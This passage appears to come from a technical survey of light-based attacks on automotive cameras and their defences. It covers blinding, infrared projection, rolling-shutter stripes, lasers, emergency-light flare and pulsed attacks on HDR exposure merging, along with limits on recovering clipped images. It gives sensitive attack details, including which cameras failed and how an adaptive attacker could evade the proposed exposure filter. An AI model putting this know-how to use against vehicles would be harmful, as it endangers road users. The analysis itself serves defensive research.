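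where p is the detection rate, p₀ the rate without the attacking light, E the light level at the lens, E₅₀ the level that halves the detection rate and k the steepness of the fall. The benefit is the ratio

G = E₅₀(HDR) / E₅₀(ordinary)

If G is 1, HDR has not helped. The earlier calculations for an idealised 120-decibel sensor gave values of G from about 4.5, for a stop sign under stray light, to 412, if only saturation matters. Measuring G would show which estimate is closer to how a real detector behaves.

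The ordinary and HDR cameras should have the same lens, resolution and position behind the same windscreen, and their ISPs should be tuned with equal effort. If the HDR sensor's separate readings are available, testers can also process one capture twice, first with all the readings and then with a single reading, so that both images show the same instant and contain the same stray light. The separate ordinary camera is still needed, because the HDR sensor's long exposure may be one that an ordinary camera would never use. Testing a third camera with learned exposure control would show how much of the benefit requires the HDR sensor.

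Testers should train each detector on images from the camera it will use, because a detector trained on ordinary pictures might perform poorly on HDR data for reasons unrelated to the attack. *ILLRAW* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in raw images, points out that raw values often crowd into a narrow part of the available range, and that tone mapping improves detection by spreading them out. Testers should also include several detectors because of the differences that Contreras and colleagues found.

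The scenes should include objects with high and low contrast, such as a reflective sign and a pedestrian in dark clothes, by day and at night. Existing photographs will not supply enough suitable cases. *HDR4CV adversarial illumination dataset* describes scenes that researchers composed with difficult lighting, because a flashlight reflected from walls and ceilings is unlikely to produce the high contrasts they wanted. The dataset is smaller than specialised driving datasets but deliberately covers the hard cases. A blinding test would also need specially composed scenes, each recorded with and without the attacking light.

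Testers should count independent set-ups, each with a new site, object or background, because a thousand frames of one motionless sign amount to little more than one trial. By the usual statistical conventions, showing that HDR raises the detection rate from 50 to 80 percent takes roughly 40 set-ups per camera, and showing a rise from 90 to 95 percent takes more than 400. Testing both cameras on the same set-ups usually reduces these numbers, because each scene serves as its own control.

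For every picture, the testers should record missed objects, false detections and the contrast-to-noise ratio between object and background, in both the raw data and the processed image. They could add the IEEE standard's contrast measures, which are included in Image Engineering's *Automotive Camera Testing*. Plotting these measures against the detection rate would provide the threshold for machine vision that Koren's contrast chart lacked. An engineer could then use a bench measurement to estimate missed signs for each new sensor, instead of repeating the whole road test.

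In the final part of the test, a separate team that knows how each camera works should try to blind it with any light within an agreed, safe power limit. The testers would report the lowest detection rate this team achieves alongside G for a steady light. HDR might do very well against the steady light but fail against the light the team chooses, particularly if the camera merges exposures taken at different times.

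## Light attacks that do not depend on saturation

An attacker who knows that a camera has HDR may add false information to the scene instead of trying to blind the camera. A defender can tell the two attacks apart by imagining the same lens, exposure and detector with a sensor that never clips. If the misleading image would still reach the detector, more dynamic range would not stop the attack.

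With enough dynamic range, a lamp beside a stop sign no longer leaves a white patch in the image, because every pixel records how much light it received. However, stray light from the lamp still covers the sign and adds noise. The test therefore works best when applied to each effect of a light separately.

### Projected and infrared patterns

A projector adds light to a surface that daylight or headlights already illuminate. The signal from one point on the surface is

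s = k · ρ · (E_a + E_p)

where ρ is the fraction of light the surface reflects, E_a the existing light, E_p the projected light and k a constant for the camera and its exposure. The pattern is brighter than its surroundings by the ratio E_p / E_a, which does not depend on how much charge a pixel can hold. Suppose a projection makes part of the example stop sign's lettering 20 percent brighter. It adds 280 electrons to 1,400, about 7 times the noise, and the pixel is still less than 7 percent full. A sensor that never clips would record the same pattern.

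In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) used a drone-mounted projector to show false traffic signs to a commercial Mobileye system in a moving car. They examined how ambient light and the colour, shape and size of the projection affected the result. In their survey, Kühr and colleagues also cite a projection study that evaluated a countermeasure to its own attack.

Infrared patterns work the same way but are invisible to people. Image sensors respond to near-infrared light, and many vehicle cameras have no filter against it, partly because a filter would make them less sensitive at night. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) projected infrared patterns onto traffic signs and reached success rates of up to 100 percent. They could also make a network misclassify a sign as a particular other sign, which is more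 dangerous than a random error. As a defence, they tested software that finds the pattern by dividing the image into regions, with an F1 score of up to 99 percent.

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used a spinning arm of LEDs to draw infrared shapes in front of signs. In the filter test, two classifiers misread every image when the camera had no infrared filter, but read every image correctly when the same type of sensor had one. In drive-by tests in a car park, seven classifiers misread between 23 and 98 percent of the frames, depending on the network and the run. Among the object detectors, YOLO11 failed on the stop sign at all but the shortest distance, while Faster R-CNN failed in only one of eight conditions.

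The camera in these tests had an HDR mode, but Kühr and colleagues do not state whether they used it. HDR might have changed the image somewhat, because the centre of the infrared shape was saturated in all three colours. A sensor with more range would show the centre as magenta instead of white, but the false shape would remain. The attack also depended on the shape's position. When they moved the same display to a part of the sign that their simulation had not selected, one classifier's error rate at the shorter distances fell from 100 percent to less than 6 percent. The number of saturated pixels would be a poor predictor of that drop.

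Their software defence depends on clipping because it finds saturated regions and checks whether the pixels around them are unusually strong in red and blue. In more than 180,000 images, it caught 55 to 99 percent of attacks, depending on the test, and it raised two false alarms in about 27,000 clean images. It would need a redesign for a sensor that does not clip, but it might then work better because the magenta tint would cover the whole shape instead of only its edge.

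### Stripes, reflections and coloured lasers

A flickering light can look steady to a person but leave stripes in a rolling-shutter image. In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) lit a traffic sign with flickering LEDs. As the car passed, the software misclassified the sign in up to 94 percent of frames. The stripes are real differences in the light that reached each row, so a sensor that never saturates would record them too. Guo and colleagues discuss countermeasures in the sensor, the recognition network and the driving system. A sensor that exposes all rows at once would remove the stripes, although the sign's overall colour could still change from frame to frame.

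The success rate per frame matters because a vehicle tracks objects over time. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues rate an attack's continuity as medium at best if it works in fewer than 90 percent of frames. They also note that tracking can make an intermittent error continuous. Tracking that compensates for a brief missed detection can therefore also prolong a false one.

Lens reflections can place a false object in the frame without anything appearing on the road. Some of the light entering a lens bounces between its glass surfaces and forms a faint second image, called a ghost, away from the source. An attacker can shape the light so that the ghost resembles an object. The survey by Kühr and colleagues treats such attacks separately from ordinary projection because they exploit the camera's own properties. The ghost forms before the light reaches the sensor, so a sensor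 that never clipped would still record it. But a wider dynamic range could help a defender by recording the source's true brightness, which would let software check whether a suspicious object looks like a much fainter copy of the source.

Lasers can also target traffic lights to make software misread them. The laser may light up the lamp itself or, under a rolling shutter, lay a coloured band across its image. Dynamic range can make some difference here. Suppose a red lamp produces 60,000 electrons in a red pixel and 6,000 in a green one, and a green laser adds 20,000 to the green pixel. On the ordinary sensor, both pixels clip at 25,500 and the lamp no longer looks red. A sensor that never clips would record 60,000 and 26,000, so the lamp would still look reddish. HDR therefore raises the amount of light the attacker needs but does not prevent the attack, because a stronger laser could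 still make green dominate and the sensor would accurately record the wrong colour. For laser patterns on other objects, Kühr and colleagues mention including the patterns in the detector's training as one defence.

### How much of the emergency-light effect is clipping?

Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system collided with some 16 stationary emergency vehicles between 2018 and 2021, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*. Investigators named driver distraction as a primary cause. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) examined in *PaniCar* whether the flashing lights could also have affected the software that detects cars.

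Researchers fitted emergency lights to a parked car and filmed it with a Tesla Model 3's front camera. The SSD detector gave the car a confidence score of 0.98 in one frame with the lights off and 0.03 in another with them on. Scores from YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN fell below 0.4 in some frames. Scores also fluctuated in time with the lights in footage from six other driver-assistance cameras. Three object trackers failed to make up for the missed detections.

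Feldman and colleagues attribute the effect to flare, which changed the car's colours in the picture. Flare can do this with or without saturating pixels. They did not compare HDR with ordinary recording, but their other experiments give some indirect evidence about how much clipping contributes.

| Finding | Expected if pixels clip | Expected from flare without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Slower shutter speeds made scores less stable | Yes, because pixels collect more light | No, because light from the car and the flare increase together |
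| Higher ISO (more gain) made scores more stable | No, because the output clips sooner | Perhaps slightly, if read noise falls |
| Scores fluctuated most in the dark | Yes, because cameras are most sensitive then | Yes, because the car reflects little other light |
| Average scores were lower at 3 metres than at 10 | Yes, because more pixels saturate | Yes, because the flare is stronger |
| Retraining raised detection scores | Only where part of the car is still visible | Yes, because the car is still in the image |

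The shutter result is the best evidence for clipping, because a longer exposure should otherwise make a dark car easier to detect. Feldman and colleagues also report that the lights significantly saturated the picture at close range. The ISO result is evidence against clipping, but it is harder to interpret. Both tests used a phone camera, and it is unclear from the description of the ISO test whether the shutter speed stayed the same. If the phone shortened its exposure as the ISO rose, the two results could have the same cause.

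Retraining better shows whether an attack depends on saturation, because it leaves the sensor unchanged. Feldman and colleagues added artificial flashes to about 27,500 night-time photographs, retrained three detectors on the enlarged set and tested them on real videos of emergency vehicles. The average score for cars from one detector, Faster R-CNN, rose from 0.63 to 0.80. The artificial flashes were in random places, so the detector could not learn that a flashing light means a car. Retraining cannot restore light that the sensor failed to record, so many frames must still have contained enough of the car to detect. The results include scores for cars but not false detections, so the gain may be less useful than it looks.

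Their full defence, Caracetamol, also includes a flare-removal network. The retrained detector runs on the cleaned frame and the original detector on the untouched one, and the software combines their results. Flare removal and retraining together raised YOLOv3's average score from 0.50 to 0.71, while retraining alone raised it to 0.54. Flare removal added almost nothing for Faster R-CNN, and SSD improved only from 0.49 to 0.56. Four existing flare-removal methods lowered Faster R-CNN's average score to between 0.44 and 0.59. They were designed to make pictures look better, which evidently does not ensure that a detector can use the results.

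Clipping probably matters most when the lights are close or the exposure is long. In other conditions, unsaturated flare may hide a dark car much as stray light hid the dim object in the earlier calculation. HDR would help with clipping but do little about unsaturated flare. The published results are not enough to estimate what percentage of missed detections each effect causes. With raw recordings, an engineer could estimate this by counting the clipped pixels on the car in each frame where the detector missed it.

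The effect on vehicles now on the road is also uncertain. Feldman and colleagues do not know whether any carmaker uses the detectors they tested, and Ben-Gurion University says most systems may already be protected against flashing lights. But the US road-safety regulator told the researchers that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to emergency lights in some circumstances.

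### A laser stripe that is partly saturated

A flickering laser aimed at the camera combines blinding with a rolling-shutter pattern. In *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks*, Stein and Stern (2023) used a weak laser to put bright stripes across a laptop camera's picture of a coffee mug. A person would see only the light's low average brightness, but the camera recorded each flash at full strength in a band of rows. A classifier mislabelled the mug in 85 percent of 254 trials in a dark room. Stein and Stern did not test a defence or an HDR sensor.

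Their simulation treats each row as either dazzled or clean, and its stripes matched the real ones with a fit of 93 percent, which suggests that most of the affected rows were close to saturation. When each flash delivered more light, the error rate approached 100 percent, although by their model the number of affected rows would barely have changed.

With a sensor that never clips, the sign would remain visible through the stripes. Suppose a flash adds 50,000 electrons to every pixel showing the example stop sign. The ordinary sensor clips and loses the sign inside the stripe, while the ideal sensor keeps the difference of 1,000 electrons between the lettering and the red face, at about 4.4 times the noise. But the ideal sensor also records the edge of the stripe, a step of 50,000 electrons, which is 50 times the contrast within the sign. That edge might mislead the detector even though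 the sign is still in the image.

A wider dynamic range prevents the loss of information but leaves the striped pattern in the image. Software could then estimate the extra light in each stripe and subtract it, which is impossible once the pixels have clipped. But a tone-mapping curve that gives most of its output levels to the stripes would reduce the sign's contrast again.

The length of the exposure may matter as much as the sensor's range. The number of rows that a very short flash reaches is approximately

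R = t_exp / t_row

where t_exp is the exposure time of each row and t_row the delay between reading one row and the next. A longer exposure spreads each flash over more rows and also collects more light from the scene, so the stripe becomes wider and fainter in comparison. An HDR sensor with long exposures might therefore turn narrow stripes into a broad veil.

### Could a wider range make faint patterns easier to record?

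A sensor that records more of the real scene should also record more of what an attacker adds to it. None of the studies described here compared the same faint projection with HDR on and off, so what follows is conjecture based on how sensors work.

The effect could be largest on bright surfaces. Suppose a sunlit white sign produces 40,000 electrons per pixel, and a projected pattern adds 5 percent, or 2,000. An ordinary sensor that clips at 25,500 electrons records the same value with or without the pattern. An HDR sensor records the difference, which is about 10 times the noise. Clipping would protect the ordinary camera from this projection, but it would also erase any real markings of similar contrast.

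Lower read noise could have a similar effect in the dark. If a pattern adds 15 electrons to a background of 20, the difference is 1.3 times the total noise when read noise is 10.5 electrons, as in the example pixel, and 3.2 times when read noise is 1.4 electrons. Tone mapping could further increase the pattern's contrast, as it did for neighbouring patches in Koren's phone test.

Long exposures might also help attacks that use spinning infrared displays. A camera records the whole shape only if its exposure lasts at least one turn of the display's arm, so Kühr and colleagues could not use their display in bright daylight, when exposures are short. HDR sensors that expose for longer to capture flickering LED lamps might relax that limit, although the display would still have to be bright enough to show up against sunlight.

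A pattern that the camera records may still not mislead the detector. Many shadows and stains on real signs change brightness by more than 5 percent, so a well-trained network may not be affected by a change that small. A defender could test this by projecting a faint pattern onto a sign, recording it with HDR on and off, and comparing the pattern's contrast in the raw images and the detector's errors.

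## Pulsed light against cameras that merge several exposures

Temporal HDR relies on the scene and its lighting staying the same from one exposure to the next. *Scene Segmentation-Based Luminance Adjustment for Multi-Exposure Image Fusion* (2019) lists a static scene and a camera on a tripod among the conditions for earlier merging methods, and a camera on a moving car meets neither. Ordinary LED flicker can also break the assumption, as in the earlier traffic light example. Domeke and colleagues tested an attack, which they call FLASH, that breaks it deliberately by aiming a pulsed lamp at the camera. On one camera, the attack made the picture darker than it was without the lamp.

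### How extra light can darken a picture

A long exposure is more likely than a short one to overlap a pulse, so the pulses usually add different amounts of light to the exposures that the camera merges. In the earlier example of a camera with exposures of 50, 6.25 and 0.8 milliseconds, a dim surface that produces 100 electrons per millisecond gives readings of 5,000, 625 and 80 electrons, which all imply the same brightness. If a pulse adds 15,000 electrons to the longest exposure and none to the others, the longest exposure implies 400 electrons per millisecond, while the other two still imply 100.

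In the analysis by Domeke and colleagues, the merged estimate becomes

r′ = r + f · w_k / Σ wᵢ

where r is the estimate without the pulse, f the extra light in the corrupted exposure, w_k the weight of that exposure and Σ wᵢ the sum of all the weights. Here f is 300 electrons per millisecond. With the noise-based weights described earlier, the longest exposure's share of the total weight falls from 90 percent to 69, because a brighter reading has more photon noise. The estimate comes to about 306, so the surface appears three times as bright as it is.

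Tone mapping can darken parts of the picture in response to this overestimate. Domeke and colleagues suggest that it compresses the output as if the whole scene had become brighter. If the extra light were even, this would only cancel the error, but light from a lamp is uneven. If the lamp triples the estimate for the dim surface and raises the brightest part of the frame twentyfold, a curve that scales the picture to fit its brightest part would show the surface at 15 percent of its earlier level.

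The merged picture can also darken if the pulse saturates the longest exposure and the software discards it. Software that divides each reading by its exposure time still gets the right brightness from the middle exposure, though with more noise. But some methods blend the exposures without that division, favouring pixels with good contrast, strong colour and medium brightness. Without the longest exposure, they have to rely on the middle one, in which the surface is an eighth as bright.

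Which of these effects dominates depends on the camera's merging software, so the same pulses may darken one camera's picture and brighten another's.

### Simulated scenes and seven cameras

Domeke and colleagues began with a computer-generated indoor scene under day and night lighting. They compared each output with the same scene without the attack, using negative scores for darkening. At night, the score fell from −15 percent with the weakest source to −80 percent with the strongest, and some arrangements produced an almost black frame. In daytime, the effect stayed below about 8 percent even in the most favourable arrangement, and stronger sources made the picture slightly brighter. Distance and inaccurate aiming also weakened the attack. Because the score can fall below −100 percent, it is more useful for comparing conditions than for judging how much brightness a picture lost.

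They then tested seven real cameras indoors in low light: a phone, a compact camera, two home security cameras and three Raspberry Pi cameras. One of the Raspberry Pi cameras took single exposures, without HDR, for comparison. Each camera recorded the scene without the lamp, with a steady light, with random flashing and with FLASH. The steady light was as bright at the camera as the pulsed one, which helps separate the effect of the pulses from ordinary glare. Comparing FLASH with random flashing helps show whether the rhythm matters or any flicker would have the same effect.

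The table compares FLASH with both control lights. The first figure in each cell is relative to steady light, and the second is relative to random flashing. A severely darkened frame is at least 50 percent darker than the matching control frame, and an extremely darkened frame is at least 80 percent darker.

| Camera | Severely darkened frames (%) | Extremely darkened frames (%) | Median brightness change (%) |
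|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0 / 25.1 | 50.0 / 24.9 | +214 / +10 |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7 / 33.5 | 33.7 / 33.5 | −43 / −47 |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0 / 19.7 | 0 / 8.0 | +318 / +162 |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | +351 / +4 |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | +159 / −7 |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | −5 / −5 |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (no HDR) | 27.0 / 30.3 | 1.0 / 6.3 | −42 / +269 |

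Only the iPhone and the Wyze camera often produced frames that were extremely dark compared with those under steady light. Half of the iPhone's frames were this dark, yet its median frame was much brighter, so the video must have switched between very dark and very bright frames. Three other cameras mainly produced brighter pictures. On the onn camera, the contrast-to-noise ratio between the test target and its background fell by 49 percent relative to steady light. A test that measured only average brightness would have missed this loss because overall brightness hardly changed.

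The percentages for the Wyze camera can mislead because they compare FLASH with a scene brightened by a lamp. The median brightness was 11.2 units without the lamp, 68.2 under steady light, 81.5 under random flashing and 9.0 under FLASH. The FLASH picture was only about 20 percent darker than the original night scene, which was already close to black. Much of the "extreme darkening" is the absence of the brightening seen under the two control lights, steady and random. The result still supports the idea that timing matters, since both controls brightened the picture and FLASH did not.

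A separate test of the Wyze camera gives stronger evidence because it was repeated. The camera switches on its own spotlight or infrared lamp when it classifies visibility as low, and it did so in all ten trials with FLASH and in none of the twenty control trials. By contrast, the saved data contain only 28 recordings, one for each combination of the seven cameras and four conditions in the table. The iPhone's 1,299 frames come from one set-up, so they don't establish how often the attack would succeed in others.

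More than a quarter of the frames from the camera without HDR were severely darkened, so pulsed light can disturb a picture even when no exposures are merged, perhaps through automatic exposure. Domeke and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that extreme darkening was much rarer on that camera. But the HDR cameras differed from it in many other ways, including lenses, sensors and processing. Recording the same scene on one camera with HDR on and off would isolate the effect of merging much better. The laser experiment with the stop sign included that comparison on a Raspberry Pi camera, so it is possible on at least some hardware.

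Other light in the scene weakened the attack on real cameras too. Compared with no lamp, FLASH changed the iPhone's median brightness by +60 units in darkness, −6 at 27 lux and −5 at 239 lux. Bright street lighting provides roughly 27 lux, so the attack would work better on an unlit road than on a well-lit one. However, these medians do not show whether occasional very dark frames remained.

### A parked car running OpenPilot

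The test closest to real driving used a comma 3X, a windscreen-mounted device that runs the open-source driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The car stayed parked outdoors while the device filmed a speed-limit sign, a traffic cone, a pedestrian and a general road scene. Domeke and colleagues used their earlier tests to choose an arrangement that favoured the attack. The table shows how the image around each object changed compared with the same view with the lamp off.

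| Object | Median brightness change (%) | Brightness change in the darkest frame (%) | Severely darkened frames (%) | Lowest change in contrast-to-noise ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | +234 | −62 | 23.0 | −91 |
| Speed-limit sign | +102 | +21 | 0 | +44 |
| Pedestrian | +305 | +204 | 0 | +211 |

The cone lost nearly all its contrast in some frames but became brighter in most. The areas around the sign and the pedestrian were brighter in every frame, and their contrast with the background increased. But glare and a dark horizontal band hid other parts of the road, which contrast measured around a chosen object does not capture.

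This experiment had no steady-light or random-flashing control, so it cannot separate the effect of unequal exposures from that of a bright lamp shining into the lens. The dark band is also ambiguous, because pulsed light can create bands through the rolling shutter too. The lamp degraded the camera's video, but the evidence linking this to HDR merging comes mainly from the indoor tests.

OpenPilot's display also showed a green path on the clear road and a red, blocked path when an object was present, but it showed neither under FLASH. Domeke and colleagues did not observe the software's internal state, so the missing path might mean that OpenPilot missed the object, or that it recognised a poor picture and stopped proposing a route, which would be much safer. They state that the test does not establish a failure of object detection, sensor fusion, planning or vehicle control. In a vehicle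 with radar or lidar, those sensors might still register the obstacle.

Running an object detector on the recorded frames would be a useful next step. Feldman and colleagues did this for emergency lights, and their results show why average brightness is a poor substitute for detector scores. A car lit by blue lights kept a confidence score above 0.9 in about 90 percent of frames, but under red and blue lights together, about 20 percent of the scores fell below 0.4. A detector might similarly work on some of FLASH's dark frames and fail on bright ones with heavy glare.

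### Sensors that combine both kinds of HDR

Domeke and colleagues limited their study to temporal HDR and do not expect FLASH to transfer directly to sensors that collect all their information at once. But many sensors, including onsemi's AR0823AT, combine the two methods. Willassen, Webster and colleagues describe an OmniVision split-pixel sensor that takes a long exposure with the large photodiode, a short one with the small photodiode, and another, very short one with the large photodiode. OmniVision's product description of an automotive sensor, *OX03C10-E66Y-001D*, lists a mode that also adds a staggered, very short exposure to the split-pixel readings.

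On such a sensor, the damage would probably be limited to the brightest parts of the picture. A pulse during the main interval reaches both photodiodes, so their readings still agree. The very short exposure may miss the pulse, but the merged image uses it only where the other readings have clipped. The risk grows if the lamp is strong enough to clip both photodiodes over much of the frame. A defender therefore needs to know which readings overlap in time and at what light level the sensor switches to one that doesn't overlap with them, and neither can be learned from a label such as "split pixel".

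### Rejecting the inconsistent exposure

Domeke and colleagues propose a defence that checks the exposures before the camera merges them. A filter measures the brightness of each exposure and compares it with a clean or recent reference. If one exposure deviates too far, the software leaves it out or gives it almost no weight, then builds the frame from the others. The vehicle still receives a picture, whereas rejecting the entire frame would leave a gap.

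Commercial cameras do not output their separate exposures, so Domeke and colleagues tested the filter on synthetic sets of three, made from simulated night scenes. They added false light only to the longest exposure. The filter found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean exposures. The median deviation in the output's brightness fell from 60.46 percent to 12.60 percent. The prototype needed 109 milliseconds for each set, during which a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 3 metres. It was unoptimised Python code, so this time is weak evidence of how fast a version built into a camera would run.

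The perfect detection rate is less impressive because every attack in the test had the same form. No attack corrupted the short or middle exposure, or several exposures at once, and the filter could reject only one exposure. The test also measured brightness, not whether objects were detected.

Rejecting an exposure restores the frame's brightness more easily than its detail. In the three-exposure example, the dim surface's signal-to-noise ratio falls from about 70 in the longest exposure to 23 in the middle one. For a surface a twentieth as bright, it falls from 13 to less than 3. A pedestrian in dark clothes could therefore be lost in the noise even if the frame had the right average brightness. The filter prevents the false light from corrupting the merge but cannot replace the detail in dark areas that the rejected exposure should have supplied.

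Where the exposures are merged also determines who can add a filter that rejects individual exposures. onsemi describes a design that holds the first two exposures in buffers on the sensor, then combines three values for each pixel when the last exposure ends. If the sensor outputs only the combined value, a carmaker cannot add the filter in the vehicle's software. The sensor maker would have to build it in or provide access to the separate readings.

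A filter with that access could compare the exposures without a stored reference. In the example, the longest exposure gives a rate of 400 electrons per millisecond and the middle one gives 100. The difference is about 58 times the noise expected in the comparison, so it would be detectable in a single pixel. The check would still work if the pulse saturated the longest exposure, because at the middle exposure's rate the longest would collect only 5,000 electrons, far below the pixel's limit of 25,500.

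### Harmless light changes and adaptive attackers

Harmless lights such as indicators, passing headlamps and emergency lights may change between one exposure and the next, which can produce the same mismatch as an attack. Domeke and colleagues note that the filter could then reject good exposures. They report no test with such changes, so the absence of false rejections in their clean scenes is weak evidence of how the filter would perform on a busy road.

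Emergency lights at night would be an especially demanding test for a filter that rejects the longest exposure at each flash. In one series, Feldman and colleagues recorded a car with flashing lights as daylight faded. The Faster R-CNN detector's lowest score for the car was 0.95 in the brightest conditions but only 0.59 in darkness. The filter would remove the exposure that best shows the unlit parts of the car, in the conditions where the detector already struggles. Rejecting only the affected parts of an exposure might do less harm. Testing either version would require recordings of the separate exposures, because ordinary video contains only the processed frames.

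Domeke and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, varying the camera's timing slightly at random so that regular pulses cannot keep hitting the same exposures. Their random-flashing control offers some indirect support because it never triggered the Wyze camera's low-visibility response, but it varied the lamp's timing rather than the camera's. Longer exposures would still be more likely to catch a pulse, so random timing might turn a lasting failure into scattered bad frames, which a tracker could bridge more easily. Random timing would need support in the camera's driver or firmware, and it could disrupt systems that expect images at regular intervals.

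An adaptive attacker could defeat a filter that can reject only one exposure by corrupting two, or avoid detection by keeping the change just below the filter's threshold. If the filter takes recent frames as its reference, a gradual change might shift that reference. Rejection might even help the attacker, because the camera loses its best view of dark objects. A fair test would therefore count missed objects as well as the corrupted exposures the filter caught.

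Comparing exposures would make some of these attacks harder, but it cannot detect extra light that affects every exposure equally. Such light has the same effect as a steady lamp, so the limits calculated earlier for saturation and stray light apply.

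## Whether a detector can recover what a saturated sensor did not record

A carmaker might prefer to keep its ordinary cameras and train the object detector to cope with strong light. Kühr and colleagues found that improving the sensor layer usually takes a lot of effort, because it means changing the vehicle's hardware and sometimes surrounding systems. Better training would avoid that effort, but it can replace a better sensor only if it makes the vehicle equally robust.

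### What equivalent robustness means

An ordinary camera with a specially trained detector is as robust as an HDR camera if it finds objects at the same rate, with the same rate of false alarms, over the same range of light levels, even when an adaptive attacker chooses the light. In symbols, the condition is

min_a D_A(E, a) ≥ min_a D_B(E, a) for every E up to E_max

where D_A is the detection rate of the ordinary camera with the trained detector, D_B that of the HDR camera, E the light level at the lens, a any attack possible at that level and E_max the highest level of interest. Each camera faces its own worst attack, because the light that best defeats one may hardly affect the other.

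Detectors have to be compared at the same false-alarm rate because a detector can always find more signs by reporting more of them. If it reported a stop sign at every white patch, it would find every stop sign hidden by saturation, but it would also report one whenever a low sun left a white patch in the image.

The condition applies at every light level because an average can hide a failure at one of them. Suppose an HDR camera detects 90 percent of signs at each of ten light levels, while an ordinary camera detects 99 percent at nine of them and 9 percent at the brightest. Both average 90 percent, but an attacker would use the brightest level, where the ordinary camera misses most signs.

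Averages over pixels can mislead in the same way. *How to cheat with metrics in single-image HDR reconstruction* (2021) examines how researchers score software that estimates an HDR picture from one ordinary exposure. In one comparison, 5 percent of the pixels had clipped. A reference version that contained their true values scored clearly better when the score covered only those pixels. A score for the whole picture depends mostly on the other 95 percent, which the camera had recorded.

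### The argument from lost information

The case against relying on training alone has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Clipping can give different scenes identical pixel values.
2. No later computation can tell identical inputs apart.
3. A detector with no other evidence must therefore guess which scene is in front of the camera.

For example, two round speed-limit signs, one for 30 and one for 80, might each produce 1,400 electrons per pixel from the white face and 100 from the dark numerals. If stray light from a lamp adds 30,000 electrons to every pixel, the totals rise to 31,400 and 30,100. The example pixel holds 25,500, so every pixel on the sign outputs its maximum value, whether the sign shows 30 or 80. An HDR sensor with enough capacity would record the 1,300-electron difference between the face and the numerals, which is about 7 times the noise.

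*Snapshot Compressive Imaging under Saturation* (2025) points out that a clipped pixel still gives a lower bound, since the true value must be at least as high as the recorded maximum. But both signs satisfy that bound, so it does not help distinguish them.

The second premise follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, state it as

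I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y)

where y is the class of the object (here 30 or 80), x the image, z anything that software computes from the image alone, and I the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. They also prove that, for two classes, the best possible classifier makes at least as many errors on z as on x. Clipping is itself a computation on the unclipped values. The best possible detector for clipped pictures therefore cannot outperform the best one for unclipped pictures of the same exposure.

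If 80 percent of the speed-limit signs on a road read 30 and the rest read 80, a detector that always outputs "30" is right 80 percent of the time, but it misreads every 80 sign. An attacker who blinds cameras only at 80 signs would cause an error every time. Choosing at random between the two outputs would raise the detector's worst-case accuracy from 0 to 50 percent, but lower its average accuracy from 80 to 50 percent.

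Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, extend this reasoning to an attacker who can make only some scenes look alike. For two equally common classes, the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve is

error = ½ · (1 − C)

C is the share of scenes left without a partner when as many scenes as possible from one class are paired with scenes from the other that the attacker can make indistinguishable from them. If a lamp can make 60 percent of the scenes with a 30 sign match scenes with an 80 sign, C is 0.4 and every classifier will be wrong at least 30 percent of the time. Bhagoji and colleagues calculated such limits for small digital changes to standard sets of small pictures, not for lamps, but their theorem covers many other kinds of change. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob,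 2020) also derives limits that apply to every classifier. More training can bring a detector's error rate closer to such a limit but not below it.

### Why a convincing restored picture is not enough

Restoration software can replace a white patch with a sharp, natural-looking sign. *X2HDR* (2026), a paper on generating HDR images, describes its method as "plausibly inpainting" clipped areas. The network in *HDR image reconstruction from a single exposure using deep CNNs* (2017) could not infer structure or detail in large areas where all the colour channels had clipped, but it sometimes estimated their brightness well enough for lighting computer graphics.

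In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) define a measurement's feasible set as all the scenes that could have produced it. For the blinded sign, this set includes the 30 sign, the 80 sign and a blank one. They prove that realistic but false details can result from the measurement itself, not only from faults in a particular network. They also offer a method for estimating, without knowing the true scene, how large such details could be, and they tested it on handwritten digits, MRI scans and satellite images. The method could also help camera engineers estimate how much the possible scenes differ before deciding whether to trust a restored picture.

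A realistic picture can be less accurate than a blurred one. The possible values are 1,300 electrons apart where the numerals of the two signs differ. A grey smear halfway between them is always wrong by 650, which is a squared error of 422,500. If the software picks one sign at random, it is right half the time and wrong by 1,300 the other half, so the average squared error is 845,000, twice as much. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) prove a related result in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, that restored images statistically indistinguishable from real ones have at least twice the uncertainty that the loss of information makes unavoidable.

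Restoration can still improve a real detector's score without contradicting the data-processing inequality, because real detectors learn from a limited number of examples and fall short of the best possible performance. Turgeman and Tirer studied a simple classifier that learns the average of each of two classes. With 1,000 measurements per example, 50 training examples per class and a moderate separation between the classes (4 on their scale), their formula gives an error rate of about 14 percent. Reducing the 1,000 measurements to 100 while preserving the difference between the classes cuts the error to about 4 percent. No processing can improve on the best possible classifier's error of 2.3 percent. If the separation is zero, as it is for two fully clipped signs, the error is 50 percent with or without processing.

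### Evidence that survives clipping

The argument is valid, but it applies only if the relevant pixels are identical and the detector has no other information to use. On real roads, at least one of these conditions often fails.

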